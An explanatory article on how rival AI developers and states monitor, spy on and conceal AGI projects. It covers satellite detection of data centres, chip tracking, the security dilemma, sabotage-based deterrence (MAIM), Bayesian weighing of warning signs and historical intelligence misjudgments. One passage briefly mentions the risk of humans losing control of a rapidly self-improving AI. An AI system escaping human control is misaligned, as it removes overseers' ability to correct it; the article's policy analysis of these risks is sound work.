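# Surveillance, espionage and secrecy between rival AI developers

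## What are rival AI developers competing for, and what do they hide?

Companies and states that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) use surveillance, espionage and secrecy to watch one another, take one another's work and guard their own. Firms in most industries do some of this, but the stakes look higher in AI because some researchers, executives and officials believe that the first owner of a sufficiently capable system could gain power over everyone else and perhaps keep it. They usually mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them. The organisations working towards such systems are frontier developers, companies or state projects whose AI is near the best existing level.

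### The prize

The prize for rival AI developers is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in chapter 5 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one project dominate all its rivals. Here and below, a lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current level. In Bostrom's account, how large the lead must be depends on the speed of the "takeoff", the passage from human-level to far superhuman AI. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before a second one starts, but if it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, possibly without any of them gaining a decisive advantage.

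If takeoff is neither very fast nor very slow, a modest lead may be enough. In Bostrom's example, takeoff lasts one year. It takes nine months to reach the point where the AI's own work drives most of its further improvement, and three months of explosive progress follow. A project that starts six months ahead of its nearest rival finishes at month twelve. The rival reaches the nine-month mark only at month fifteen, and by then the leader has had three months in which to disable it. A six-month lead is plausible, since *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 reading guide to the chapter, notes that the leaders in Bostrom's historical examples were a few months to a few years ahead. The split into nine months and three is pure assumption.

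Bostrom reasoned that if such an advantage can be won, powerful states will intervene. A government that thought a project on its own soil was close to takeoff would probably nationalise it. It might acquire a foreign project through espionage, theft, bribery, threats or conquest, and destroy one it could not acquire, especially if the host country lacked an effective deterrent. It would have to find the project first, and in 2014 Bostrom saw little sign that intelligence agencies were looking. He expected them to start once respected scientists thought superintelligence might be near, though he did not rule out that they would miss its development entirely. Tracking the leading project would be fairly easy, since it might be enough to watch the few with the most funding. Stopping all unauthorised work would be much harder, because a small team could pose as an ordinary software business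 and only people skilled enough to understand its code could tell the difference.

Bostrom's claim that AI research needs only a personal computer is out of date. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that a superintelligence project would need laboratories, data centres and chip plants on a scale that a state could probably not conceal. They also argue that superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage only if it increased military capability too fast for other states to keep pace with their own projects, and if it defeated nuclear deterrence. If both conditions hold, a state can race for superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its adversaries do not grasp what is at stake, cannot see the project, or believe that they can still win. All three exceptions depend on what the adversary knows, which is why secrecy and spying come into the argument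 so early.

### The rivals and their aims

Companies in the same country compete for customers, staff and investors, which gives them reasons both to publicize their work and to keep it secret. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes most commercial frontier developers as carrying more debt relative to income than most other industries would tolerate. It speculates that the need for funding drives frequent small releases and dramatic announcements, including some about how dangerous the models are. Such a company wants to impress investors with its results and hide its methods from competitors, but it cannot fully do both. It also has to care how its competitors behave. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Miles Brundage notes that the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said the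 company might relax its safeguards if others did so.

Rival companies in different countries have the same commercial aims as those in one country, but each can also appeal to its own government. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as insisting that the United States has to lead in AI, and Google as saying that policy decisions will determine who wins a global competition. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that OpenAI has opposed rules on the use of copyrighted material, arguing that they would hurt America's chances against China. Such statements should be treated with some caution, since they would serve the companies' interests whether or not they were true.

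States want security, and some want primacy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case for primacy in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that superintelligence would bring a military advantage comparable perhaps only to nuclear weapons, and that authoritarian states could use it for conquest. In the same year, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe this talk of a race in detail but judge that China does not so far appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

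It can also be hard to tell a company's aims from its government's. Sarah Kreps observes in her chapter of the collection that commercial developers lead much of the most advanced work, and that their timelines and incentives can differ from those of their governments. A foreign ministry that sees a company rush out a product may interpret the release as national policy.

### What a developer keeps secret

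The secrets fall into roughly five kinds, and a rival would want each for a different reason.

- Model weights are the numbers a trained AI system consists of. Whoever copies them can run the system, given enough chips, without paying to train it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attach a condition: the thief must also have the skill to use and improve what it has taken.
- Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make training cheaper or its result better. Stolen weights give a rival one system, whereas a stolen method can improve every system it trains afterwards. Some of these methods are short enough for an engineer to carry out of the building in their head.
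- Training data includes collected text and code, the judgements of paid experts, and practice tasks. A copy would save a rival the labour of assembling it. It would also reveal which abilities the developer was trying to produce.
- The abilities of unreleased systems tell a rival how far behind it really is, and so whether to hurry. Public products are an imperfect guide. Brundage recalls that around 2023 companies sometimes held back models for many months before release, and suggests that competition has since shortened the wait.
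- Plans and partnerships cover such things as chip orders, data centre sites, release dates and government contracts. A competitor with advance notice can bid for the same chips or release first. A state can work out where pressure on a supplier would hurt most.

The literature on AI races focuses on model weights, perhaps because copying a file is the easiest kind of theft to picture. The value of the other secrets is more a matter of judgement and depends largely on who obtains them. A company far behind may gain most from weights it can use immediately, while one nearly level with its rival may care more about a single good method or a release date.

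### Watching, stealing, misleading, sabotaging, guarding

Monitoring means gathering information on a rival's progress, whether secretly or openly, such as by reading its job advertisements. Theft means taking something from a rival, such as a file of weights or a method. Espionage means obtaining a rival's secrets without permission through people, devices or computer intrusion, and it can be used for monitoring or theft. Deception means giving a rival a false picture, sabotage means damaging its work, and protection means guarding against all of these.

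A developer can know what a rival is doing and still be far from able to do it, though writers often fail to separate monitoring from theft. Bostrom thought that a project which watched the leader closely might still need many months to switch to the leader's better approach. In the discussion under Grace's guide, a reader called Larks objected that somebody with access to the code could just run it. Another reader, Daniel Filan, answered that the follower might take a while to accept that its own approach had lost, and that the code might suit different computers. Larks was describing theft rather than monitoring, so the two were disagreeing about how much time theft saves.

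A hypothetical case shows how one activity provokes the next. A Chinese company sees that an American competitor has leased an enormous data centre and stopped publishing research. It cannot tell what the competitor has built, so it pays an engineer there for a copy of the model's weights. The American company discovers the leak and limits employees to the material they need for their work. It also leaves doctored test results on its servers to mislead the next intruder. The Chinese government now has less information and trusts it less. Fearing the worst, it corrupts the competitor's next training run, and American intelligence agencies greatly increase their surveillance of Chinese data centres. The same could happen with the nationalities reversed.

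### The security dilemma

States can end up in a fight that none of them wants. Kreps explains this risk in AI using the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis described in 1978. The measures that one state takes for its own safety make other states feel less safe. They cannot tell whether a new capability is for defence or attack, so they assume attack and build up in turn, which appears to confirm the first state's fears. Striking early can start to look rational if waiting seems likely to mean facing a stronger adversary. Kreps thinks AI makes this worse than nuclear weapons did, because outsiders could count missiles but cannot easily assess progress that sits in datasets, private code and closed computing clusters.

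Even security measures can look threatening to a rival, because they hide what a project is doing and some plans combine them with offensive operations. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) proposes a new data centre designed for security, along with offensive counterintelligence from the start to disrupt similar projects by adversaries. An official in Beijing who read that would have little reason to regard the data centre as purely defensive. Statements of purpose can also alarm rivals. Katzke and Futerman cite the call by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and remark that such words give China and Russia clear grounds for worry.

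It is uncertain how far the spiral would go. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons a state might not launch a preventive attack: policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not work, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and think a state might take a comparable risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Some strategists would build on that fear in a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them.

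### Can any lead be decisive?

There are good reasons to doubt that the prize exists. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in a guest contribution to Grace's guide that new technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to dominate. The inventors do further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, and they normally earn more by selling the technology than by keeping it to themselves. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. By the same arithmetic, a project with a hundred billion dollars would need a hundredfold increase, so his objection weakens as budgets grow, though a hundredfold increase is still large. A commenter replied that the team would only need to overpower the world's armies, which are a small part of the world economy. Christiano thought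 it more likely that someone would seize such a firm's assets by force.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum picture AI progress as a ladder of capability levels. Advocates of racing seem to assume that at some level the leader can dominate a rival one level below, but dominance may require a much larger gap, such as level 30 against level 15. A gap that large is hard to open. Extra computing power and data may bring diminishing returns, making it easier to catch up than to push ahead, and a follower can speed up its work by training its model on the outputs of another, which is called distillation. A state that is falling behind can also sabotage the leader or steal its model weights, since developers cannot currently keep out the most capable government hackers. According to the editors' summary of his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon adds that even a state with AGI could not count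 on disarming a nuclear opponent, which could respond with decoys, randomisation and systems cut off from any network.

Part of this objection depends on espionage being important. If leads are short because rivals steal, they will stay short only while the thefts keep succeeding, and a developer that learned to stop them might gain a long lead.

The reply to the rest is that AI may be unlike earlier technologies because it can speed up its own development. In such an "intelligence explosion", each system helps to build a better one, so a small gap in time becomes a large gap in ability, as in Bostrom's example. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sets out the full version of this view, in which a lead of months could be decisive and, past a certain point, the leader could hold its advantage indefinitely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not deny that an explosion could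 happen, but they answer that it would also raise the risk of humans losing control of the AI, in which case no state would have the advantage. This is a strong reason not to want the race, but a weaker reason to think that a leader who kept control would fail to dominate.

Neither side can settle this from evidence, because nobody has observed a takeoff. But rivals' behaviour may not depend on the answer. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the same collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, regardless of what it can actually do. A government that sees even a modest chance that the prize is real has reason to find out how close its competitors are to it.

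Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the stakes as a simple game between two developers, in which each either races or holds back. They use the numbers only to rank outcomes. The table shows one side's payoffs, first as advocates of racing see them and then after the paper's corrections for the dangers of a race and doubts about the prize.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Advocates' view | Corrected |
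|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Holds back | 3 | 3 |
| Race | Holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Hold back | Races | 0 | 0 |
| Race | Races | 2 | 1 |

In the advocates' version, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. After the corrections, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but the margin is thin. If the rival races, racing has a payoff of 1 and holding back has a payoff of 0. If the rival holds back, the two payoffs are equal. A developer therefore does better to race if it thinks there is any chance that its rival is racing, and gains nothing by racing only if it is certain that its rival is holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond that a rival's choice is not fixed, and that a state makes the other side less likely to race by holding back or offering cooperation. For this to work, the other side must be able to see that the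 state is holding back.

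## How can a developer tell how far a rival has got?

A developer has to rely on indirect evidence to judge whether a rival is racing or holding back. Anyone with an internet connection can collect some of this evidence, but other kinds require the powers of a state. Most of it concerns what the rival has bought, built or released, and working out what the rival can do from that takes a good deal of guesswork.

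### Papers, products and test scores

Developers used to learn a lot about a rival's progress from its research papers. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that in 2020 OpenAI described the design, training recipe and data of its language model GPT-3 in detail, and that in 2022 Google published measurements of how a model's abilities depend on its design, data and computing power. American frontier developers rarely publish such detail now, but several leading Chinese companies release their models' weights, which competitors can examine closely.

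A product that stays on the developer's own servers reveals less, but any company can pay for access and test it. Testers usually rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. A good score shows the minimum a model can do. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, why the upper limit is harder to find. Since late 2024, developers have offered models that spend extra computing power on reasoning before they answer, and such a model can do many tasks with more reasoning that it fails with little. A rival that tests on a modest budget may therefore underrate the model. The rival may also overrate the model if the developer trained it on tasks very like those in the test.

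### People and money

Job advertisements, new hires and departures show what a company plans to do, sometimes long before it has anything to sell. A laboratory that suddenly recruits chip designers probably plans to make chips. Competitors can collect such signs as easily as governments can, but they are better evidence of a company's intentions than of its results, and a researcher who leaves may simply have had a better offer. Specialists in verification give these signs little attention. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for checking international AI agreements, and only two include tracking where researchers work.

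Financial accounts and public records show how much a rival can afford to build. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, assumes in its *Methodology* that each gigawatt of computing equipment costs $38 billion, including buildings. A competitor that reads of a $19 billion project can therefore estimate its capacity at about half a gigawatt. Company documents are occasionally more exact. A 2024 report by the builder Crusoe gave both the power capacity and the number of chips at Stargate Abilene, OpenAI's site in Texas.

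Military procurement records are another source of evidence. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that China's armed forces published over three years. It concludes that the armed forces are acquiring advanced American chips, as well as models trained on American computing power or distilled from American models. Anybody who reads Chinese can do this kind of work. But secret purchases presumably never appear in the documents, and company accounts rarely separate the cost of training the next model from the cost of serving customers.

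### Chips, buildings and electricity

Chip sales come closer to measuring a rival's capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. Epoch attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Ownership does not show where the chips are or how they are used. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), an American think tank, finds it unclear how many chips Chinese firms have obtained through subsidiaries abroad. Orders from Southeast Asia, where many of the subsidiaries are, have surged, but so has data centre construction there. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses its computing power without a rule that makes providers identify their customers.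 A government could impose such a rule and demand the records, but a competitor has to rely on published estimates.

Outsiders get their best numbers from commercial satellite images. Epoch's analysts distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse by the presence together of cooling units on the roof or beside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. They count the cooling units and their fans and measure their size. Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling capacity indicates how much power the machines can draw. The analysts then work out which chips the owner probably has and how many of them that power could run.

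Epoch thinks that 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so if it estimates 100 megawatts, the true figure should usually be between 71 and 140. Where Epoch had another value to compare with, its cooling model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value, but it had tuned the model on the same data, which makes the close match less impressive. Epoch has also made bigger mistakes. It once confused two types of cooling and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of chips.

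In late 2026 Epoch AI's *Data centers* covered 96 sites, most of them in the United States, with 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment. Epoch estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%, so it might be missing anywhere from a fifth to more than two thirds of the total. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* put coverage at 15% in November 2025, which means it roughly tripled in about a year.

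Electrical power alone is a poor guide to a site's computing capacity. Trackers measure capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would match a site's performance. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, has the largest computing capacity of any known data centre, with 946 megawatts and 1,112,000 H100-equivalents. It gets about two and a half times as much computing from each megawatt as Horinger does. An analyst who wrongly assumed that Horinger used the same chips as Colossus 2 would have credited it with about 200,000 H100-equivalents.

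Measuring a site can be easier than finding out who uses it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates the power, computing capacity and cost of a Google site in Nebraska but labels its identification of Google DeepMind as the user "speculative". AI companies often rent their computing power under secret contracts, so a competitor may know how large a site is without knowing whether its rival trains models there.

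Companies can use this evidence almost as well as states. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis provides private companies with a tracker that relies partly on satellite images. States have better satellites, and at home they can fly over a site or demand a utility's records. Electricity records help because data centres draw a large, steady load day and night, though cryptocurrency mines and some factories do too. A state might also generate the power out of sight. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100 chips need about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce.

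### Human sources and intercepted messages

A person inside a company can reveal things that photographs don't show, such as how well an unreleased model performs or why the last training run failed. Scher and Thiergart list spies, whistleblowers, accidental leaks and formal interviews as ways to gain confidence that a rival has no secret project. But an informant may see only part of the work, or exaggerate it to seem valuable. A company can lawfully hire a rival's former staff and ask about their general experience, but not pay them for secrets.

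A developer can learn about a rival from public leaks, which are available to everyone. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, discusses its computing resources and Huawei's chips. It checks his claims against technical papers, supply-chain data and industry reports. Such checks are sensible because a leak may be wrong or deliberate.

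Intercepted communications can expose plans and test results in the researchers' own words. Scher and Thiergart suggest AI developers, data centres and chip producers as targets. States have agencies for this work, but a company that broke into a rival's messages would be committing a crime in most countries. Interception misses whatever people say only in person, and a large haul of messages takes time to sort. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will make technical collection cheap while flooding the world with disinformation and noise. It concludes that human sources will become more important. The CIA has an interest in that conclusion because it recruits such sources, but the conclusion would follow if fabricated messages became hard to tell from real ones.

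### Why computing power is easier to see than better methods

A rival's computing power is easier to observe than its training methods. Tens of thousands of chips need a building, a power supply and cooling, and they come from very few suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, and that three firms make the fast memory. An observer can watch these few companies. A better training method may be a few pages of code, and it leaves no trace outside the company until its effects show up in a product, if they ever do.

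Chip counts are a weak guide to a rival's ability, because better methods can reduce the computing power needed for a given result. If a new method halves it, 50,000 chips can do the work of 100,000, and satellite images will not show the difference. Pruet and colleagues list how much computing power is needed to reach key levels of ability among the questions that AI laboratories still have to answer. Even a perfect count of a rival's chips would therefore not show how close it was to superintelligence. The count is still useful, because a rival with very few chips would need much better methods to keep up.

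### The gap between internal and released models

Benchmarks and product tests measure released models, but a developer's best system may be unreleased. The developer chooses how long to delay a release, and has most reason to lengthen the delay when it has something worth hiding, so outsiders can't reliably estimate its position by adding a few months of progress to its latest product. A company that no longer cared about sales could stop releasing models altogether.

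Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, include this gap in a mathematical model of two competing firms. Each firm chooses how fast to develop, from zero to full speed, and in one version its rival sees new capabilities only after a fixed lag. If both firms are moving at half speed and one secretly switches to full speed, a six-month lag lets it gain an extra three months' worth of full-speed progress before its rival notices. A one-year lag doubles that gain. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that a longer lag makes restraint harder to sustain.

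The model may understate the problem. It assumes that a system earns nothing until release, but a real developer can use an unreleased system to speed up its own research. A satellite image can show that a data centre has opened, but only somebody with access to the company's people or computers could learn that an AI system there has begun to do the engineers' work.

### Finding a hidden project

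To conceal a project entirely, a state or company has to hide or disguise the building. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how the chance of finding such a site falls as the site gets smaller. They judge the chance for each size, largely from the equipment an observer could see, rather than calculating probabilities.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What shows outside | Prospect of finding it |
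|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | Very large cooling plant | Good; concealment is difficult but possible |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling plant too big for an ordinary building of that size | Mostly good, unless the owner conceals it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Much lower |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Very low |

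The dividing line at 10 megawatts rests on a single study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a method for recognising data centres in satellite images. The method found every site in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Four sites is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better than open researchers. Searching for smaller sites would still be daunting, because the world has perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

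Chip records set a rough limit on how large a hidden site could be. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million chips without a known company owner, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A single project with all of the remaining chips would be on the scale of Colossus 2, but they are more probably spread among many buyers, most of whom have nothing to hide. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) suggest also checking the suppliers of other specialised parts, but warn that data centres under water or behind strong security would be hard to find with satellite images and similar methods.

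The AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, has proposed a treaty between the United States and China. A comment on the group's post *Additional research for Plan A* quotes its estimate that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began diverting chips a year before the treaty and did so competently. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports a related estimate that the two governments could together track down 98.5% of existing chips.

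A secret project that escapes detection might still be dangerous. The same comment gives the project a median size of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than Colossus 2 has now, although the scenario assumes a world with far more chips. As a reply points out, this figure doesn't account for the chance of discovery. According to the post, members of the group had different intuitions about hidden projects and remain very uncertain. Their estimates also assume agreed inspections and access to sales records, so a state acting alone would probably miss more.

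Hidden research may be harder to find than hidden chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research, including some for finding covert projects. It ranks them by informally weighing their costs and benefits, but does not measure how often any of them would succeed.

### Arnold's observability problem

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, gives the fullest argument that outsiders will misjudge a developer's progress. Arnold was criticising MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction), which relies on threats of sabotage, because such threats are useless against a project that nobody has detected. He thinks that outsiders will watch the wrong things, that progress may be too fast for them to follow, that research takes place in too many locations, and that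 the spying may itself provoke a crisis. They could raise a false alarm or miss a real project.

In one hypothetical false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is surging ahead, when China is actually preparing a national cloud computing service. A milder case has already occurred in public. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster suspects that a military complex under construction in Beijing may hide an AI data centre. He says there is no public evidence of large computing facilities there, but adds that a government with a secret programme would conceal the evidence. By that reasoning, satellite images showing no data centre could never rule one out.

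Other warning signs are just as ambiguous. Time's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes a prediction that delivery times for Chinese generators and transformers will lengthen "mysteriously". According to the report it covers, this would be a sign that China is diverting the equipment to its own data centres. But delivery times would also lengthen if everyone were building data centres at once.

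Arnold is right that false alarms will be common. But they may not lead to sabotage, because a government can check again before it acts, and better measurement sometimes eases fears. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the computing capacity of Horinger at 7% of that of Colossus 2, which should reassure anyone in Washington who thought China had a data center of equal capacity. Sabotage becomes more likely if leaders believe they have no time to check again.

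Arnold gives R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, as an example of a missed project. The model cost considerably less to build than comparable American models, partly because of better algorithms, and its release surprised markets and officials. The example supports his claim that counting chips can mislead, but it does not show that nobody could have known about R1 beforehand. Arnold quotes *The Cipher Brief*, a security publication, which inferred that American intelligence "had not gone beyond initial research". This suggests that the agencies did not look hard enough. DeepSeek also released R1 publicly, whereas Arnold worries about a project that stays secret until it is too late.

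Whether states could miss such a project depends mainly on how much computing power superintelligence requires. If it takes hundreds of thousands of chips, as Katzke and Futerman's assumption about huge data centres implies, a rival will probably see the site months before it opens. If better methods reduce the requirement to a few thousand, the rival may see nothing. Large data centres take up to two years to build, so satellites would give outsiders a long warning that superintelligence was possible there. But the final advance could take place within days, and satellites would not show it happening.

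Arnold's point about dispersed research seems weaker, at least for now. He counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, many with several sites, and others in Europe. But Epoch's central estimate is that 96 data centres hold nearly half of the world's AI computing power, and a state could watch all of them. His point is stronger for new methods, since any of the laboratories might invent one. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that developers are learning to train models across chips with slow connections between them, which would let them spread a project over many small buildings.

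The difficulty also differs between the two countries. Arnold thinks American laboratories have been easier to penetrate because their security is lax. Chinese firms release more of their models openly but are harder to infiltrate, partly because they have close ties to a government that can watch their employees. China may therefore know more about unreleased American models than the United States knows about Chinese ones. Arnold adds that an agent who can observe a project can often steal from it too, so the target has little reason to tolerate even spying that only monitors its progress.

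### How much one warning sign is worth

Suppose an intelligence agency thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival has a hidden project. It then notices a warning sign, perhaps an unexplained order for cooling equipment. The sign appears in 60% of cases where a hidden project exists and in 10% of cases where none does. The probability that the project exists is now 40%, though many people would feel fairly sure that it was real.

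The reason is easier to see with 1,000 imaginary cases. A hidden project exists in 100 of them, and 60 of these show the sign. The other 900 have no project, but 90 of them also show the sign. So only 60 of the 150 cases with the sign, or 40%, involve a project. If the agency had looked for the sign and not found it, the chance of a project would have fallen to about 5%.

If a second sign appears at the same rates, independently of the first, 36 of the 60 real cases show both signs, compared with 9 of the 90 false ones. When both signs appear, the chance of a hidden project is therefore 36 in 45, or 80%. This result depends heavily on the agency's initial estimate. If that estimate were 1%, the same two signs would raise it only to about 27%, and nobody has a record of past superintelligence projects on which to base it.

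In practice, signs are rarely independent, because one innocent cause can produce several of them. A company that builds a large cloud service will order chips, cooling equipment and electricity at the same time. Suppose that when the first sign appears without a hidden project, the second also appears half of the time instead of 10%. The second sign then appears in 45 of the 90 false cases, and it adds almost nothing to the chance of a real project, which is now 36 in 81, or 44%.

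The observers can also make signs depend on each other. Two agencies may rely on the same informant without knowing it, or analysts who have seen one sign may search harder for another and interpret it more generously. The rival may also know which signs they look for and could fake several at once, for example by ordering equipment it does not need and letting a false rumour reach an informant.

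## How well have states judged their rivals' secret weapons programmes?

Governments had to interpret ambiguous signs like these throughout the twentieth century, and historians can now compare many of their guesses with what their rivals had. Of the six well-known cases below, governments overestimated the rival in four and underestimated it in two.

### Germany's battleships

In early 1909, reports that Germany was starting battleships ahead of its published timetable caused a political crisis in Britain. The ships were dreadnoughts, a new type that had made older battleships obsolete. Britain had expected Germany to have 13 of them by the spring of 1912, when Britain would have 18. The Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, now thought Germany would probably have 17 and might have 21, but Germany had 10 when that date came.

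The reports that Germany was starting battleships early were true. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* (2010) shows that in autumn 1908 the German navy promised two shipyards contracts that it was not due to award until April 1909. The British naval attaché in Berlin reported this in October. When one of the yards, in Danzig, refused to admit him, the Admiralty turned to Trevor Dawson, an executive of the arms firm Vickers. The yard refused Dawson too, so he walked across the ice in front of it and saw that work had begun on the keel of a large battleship. He also reported that Krupp, the German arms manufacturer, was buying 1,020 tons of nickel for the second half of 1909, about as much as the main British arms firms used in a year.

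The Admiralty wrongly assumed that ships begun early would be finished early. The head of naval intelligence thought Germany could complete a dreadnought in little more than two years, but German yards took 36 to 40 months. British visitors had admired the shipyards and gun factories, but they knew much less about the German navy's hasty design changes or the monopoly supplier that kept delivering armour plate late. A previous attaché later claimed to have told the Admiralty in August 1908 that the Germans had an innocent reason for starting early, which was to keep shipyard workers employed during a slump. A letter that Admiral Fisher, the head of the navy, wrote that month supports his claim.

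Britain had ordered two dreadnoughts in 1908. After a public campaign with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", the government agreed to build eight. Some historians suspect that the Admiralty exaggerated the danger to get the extra ships, but Seligmann thinks it was sincere. His best evidence is a private letter in which one admiral gave another the same figures of 17 and 21, with no obvious reason to mislead him.

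### The German atomic bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms could be split. Physicists who had fled the Nazis feared that Germany would use the discovery to build a bomb, and this fear was the main reason the United States first began work on its own. In 1943 the US Army created Alsos, a mission of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies across Europe looking for the German project.

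In Strasbourg in November 1944, Samuel Goudsmit, scientific head of the Alsos mission, read papers that a leading German physicist had left behind and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near making one. The following April, the mission found an experimental reactor in a cave at Haigerloch. It had never sustained a chain reaction, although an American reactor had done so in December 1942.

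The German army decided in 1942 that an atomic bomb would come too late to affect the war. The Allies assumed that Germany would pursue one as they had, because it had such good physicists and so much to gain. Their fear was reasonable given what they knew, and they could hardly have waited for proof. German scientists, in contrast, underestimated the Allies. They had judged a wartime bomb impractical, and several at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima when they heard it as prisoners in England.

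The Alsos findings did not stop the American project, which by then employed more than 100,000 people. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944 because there was no longer a German bomb to deter, but few if any of his colleagues followed him.

### The first Soviet atomic bomb

In October 1946, American intelligence analysts predicted that the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, observes that their forecasts became more precise but less accurate. They repeated the 1953 date on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. According to the historian William Burr (2009), they did so again on 20 September, three weeks after the test.

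The analysts' main error was to underestimate the Soviet Union's supply of uranium. The United States and Britain had bought up the world's richest ore, and prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little of its own. Then an informant at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made three to five tons of calcium a year. The only use for so much calcium of that purity was to extract uranium metal, and the shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons of it a month.

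In June 1947 the analysts recognised that the evidence implied two large Soviet reactors. They reasoned that the Soviet Union had too little ore for a project of that size, so the project must be going badly. They could have concluded instead that their estimate of the ore was wrong. Soviet miners were digging usable ore in the Urals.

Analysts discounted other evidence too. A July 1949 estimate, since published by the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents, mentions a finished Soviet plant that looked designed to extract plutonium, another material for bombs. The analysts thought they might be misreading the evidence, or that the Soviets had built the plant before they had any plutonium to extract. A memorandum to President Truman, which Atomic Archive reproduces as *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, reported that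 the Soviet leadership had been "seriously disturbed by the lack of progress" in the summer of 1947. That may well have been true, but the project succeeded only two years later.

Analysts also based their timetable for the Soviet bomb on the American project. Steury points out that they made no allowance for what Soviet scientists could learn from spies, published accounts and captured Germans, or for the advantage of knowing that a bomb would work.

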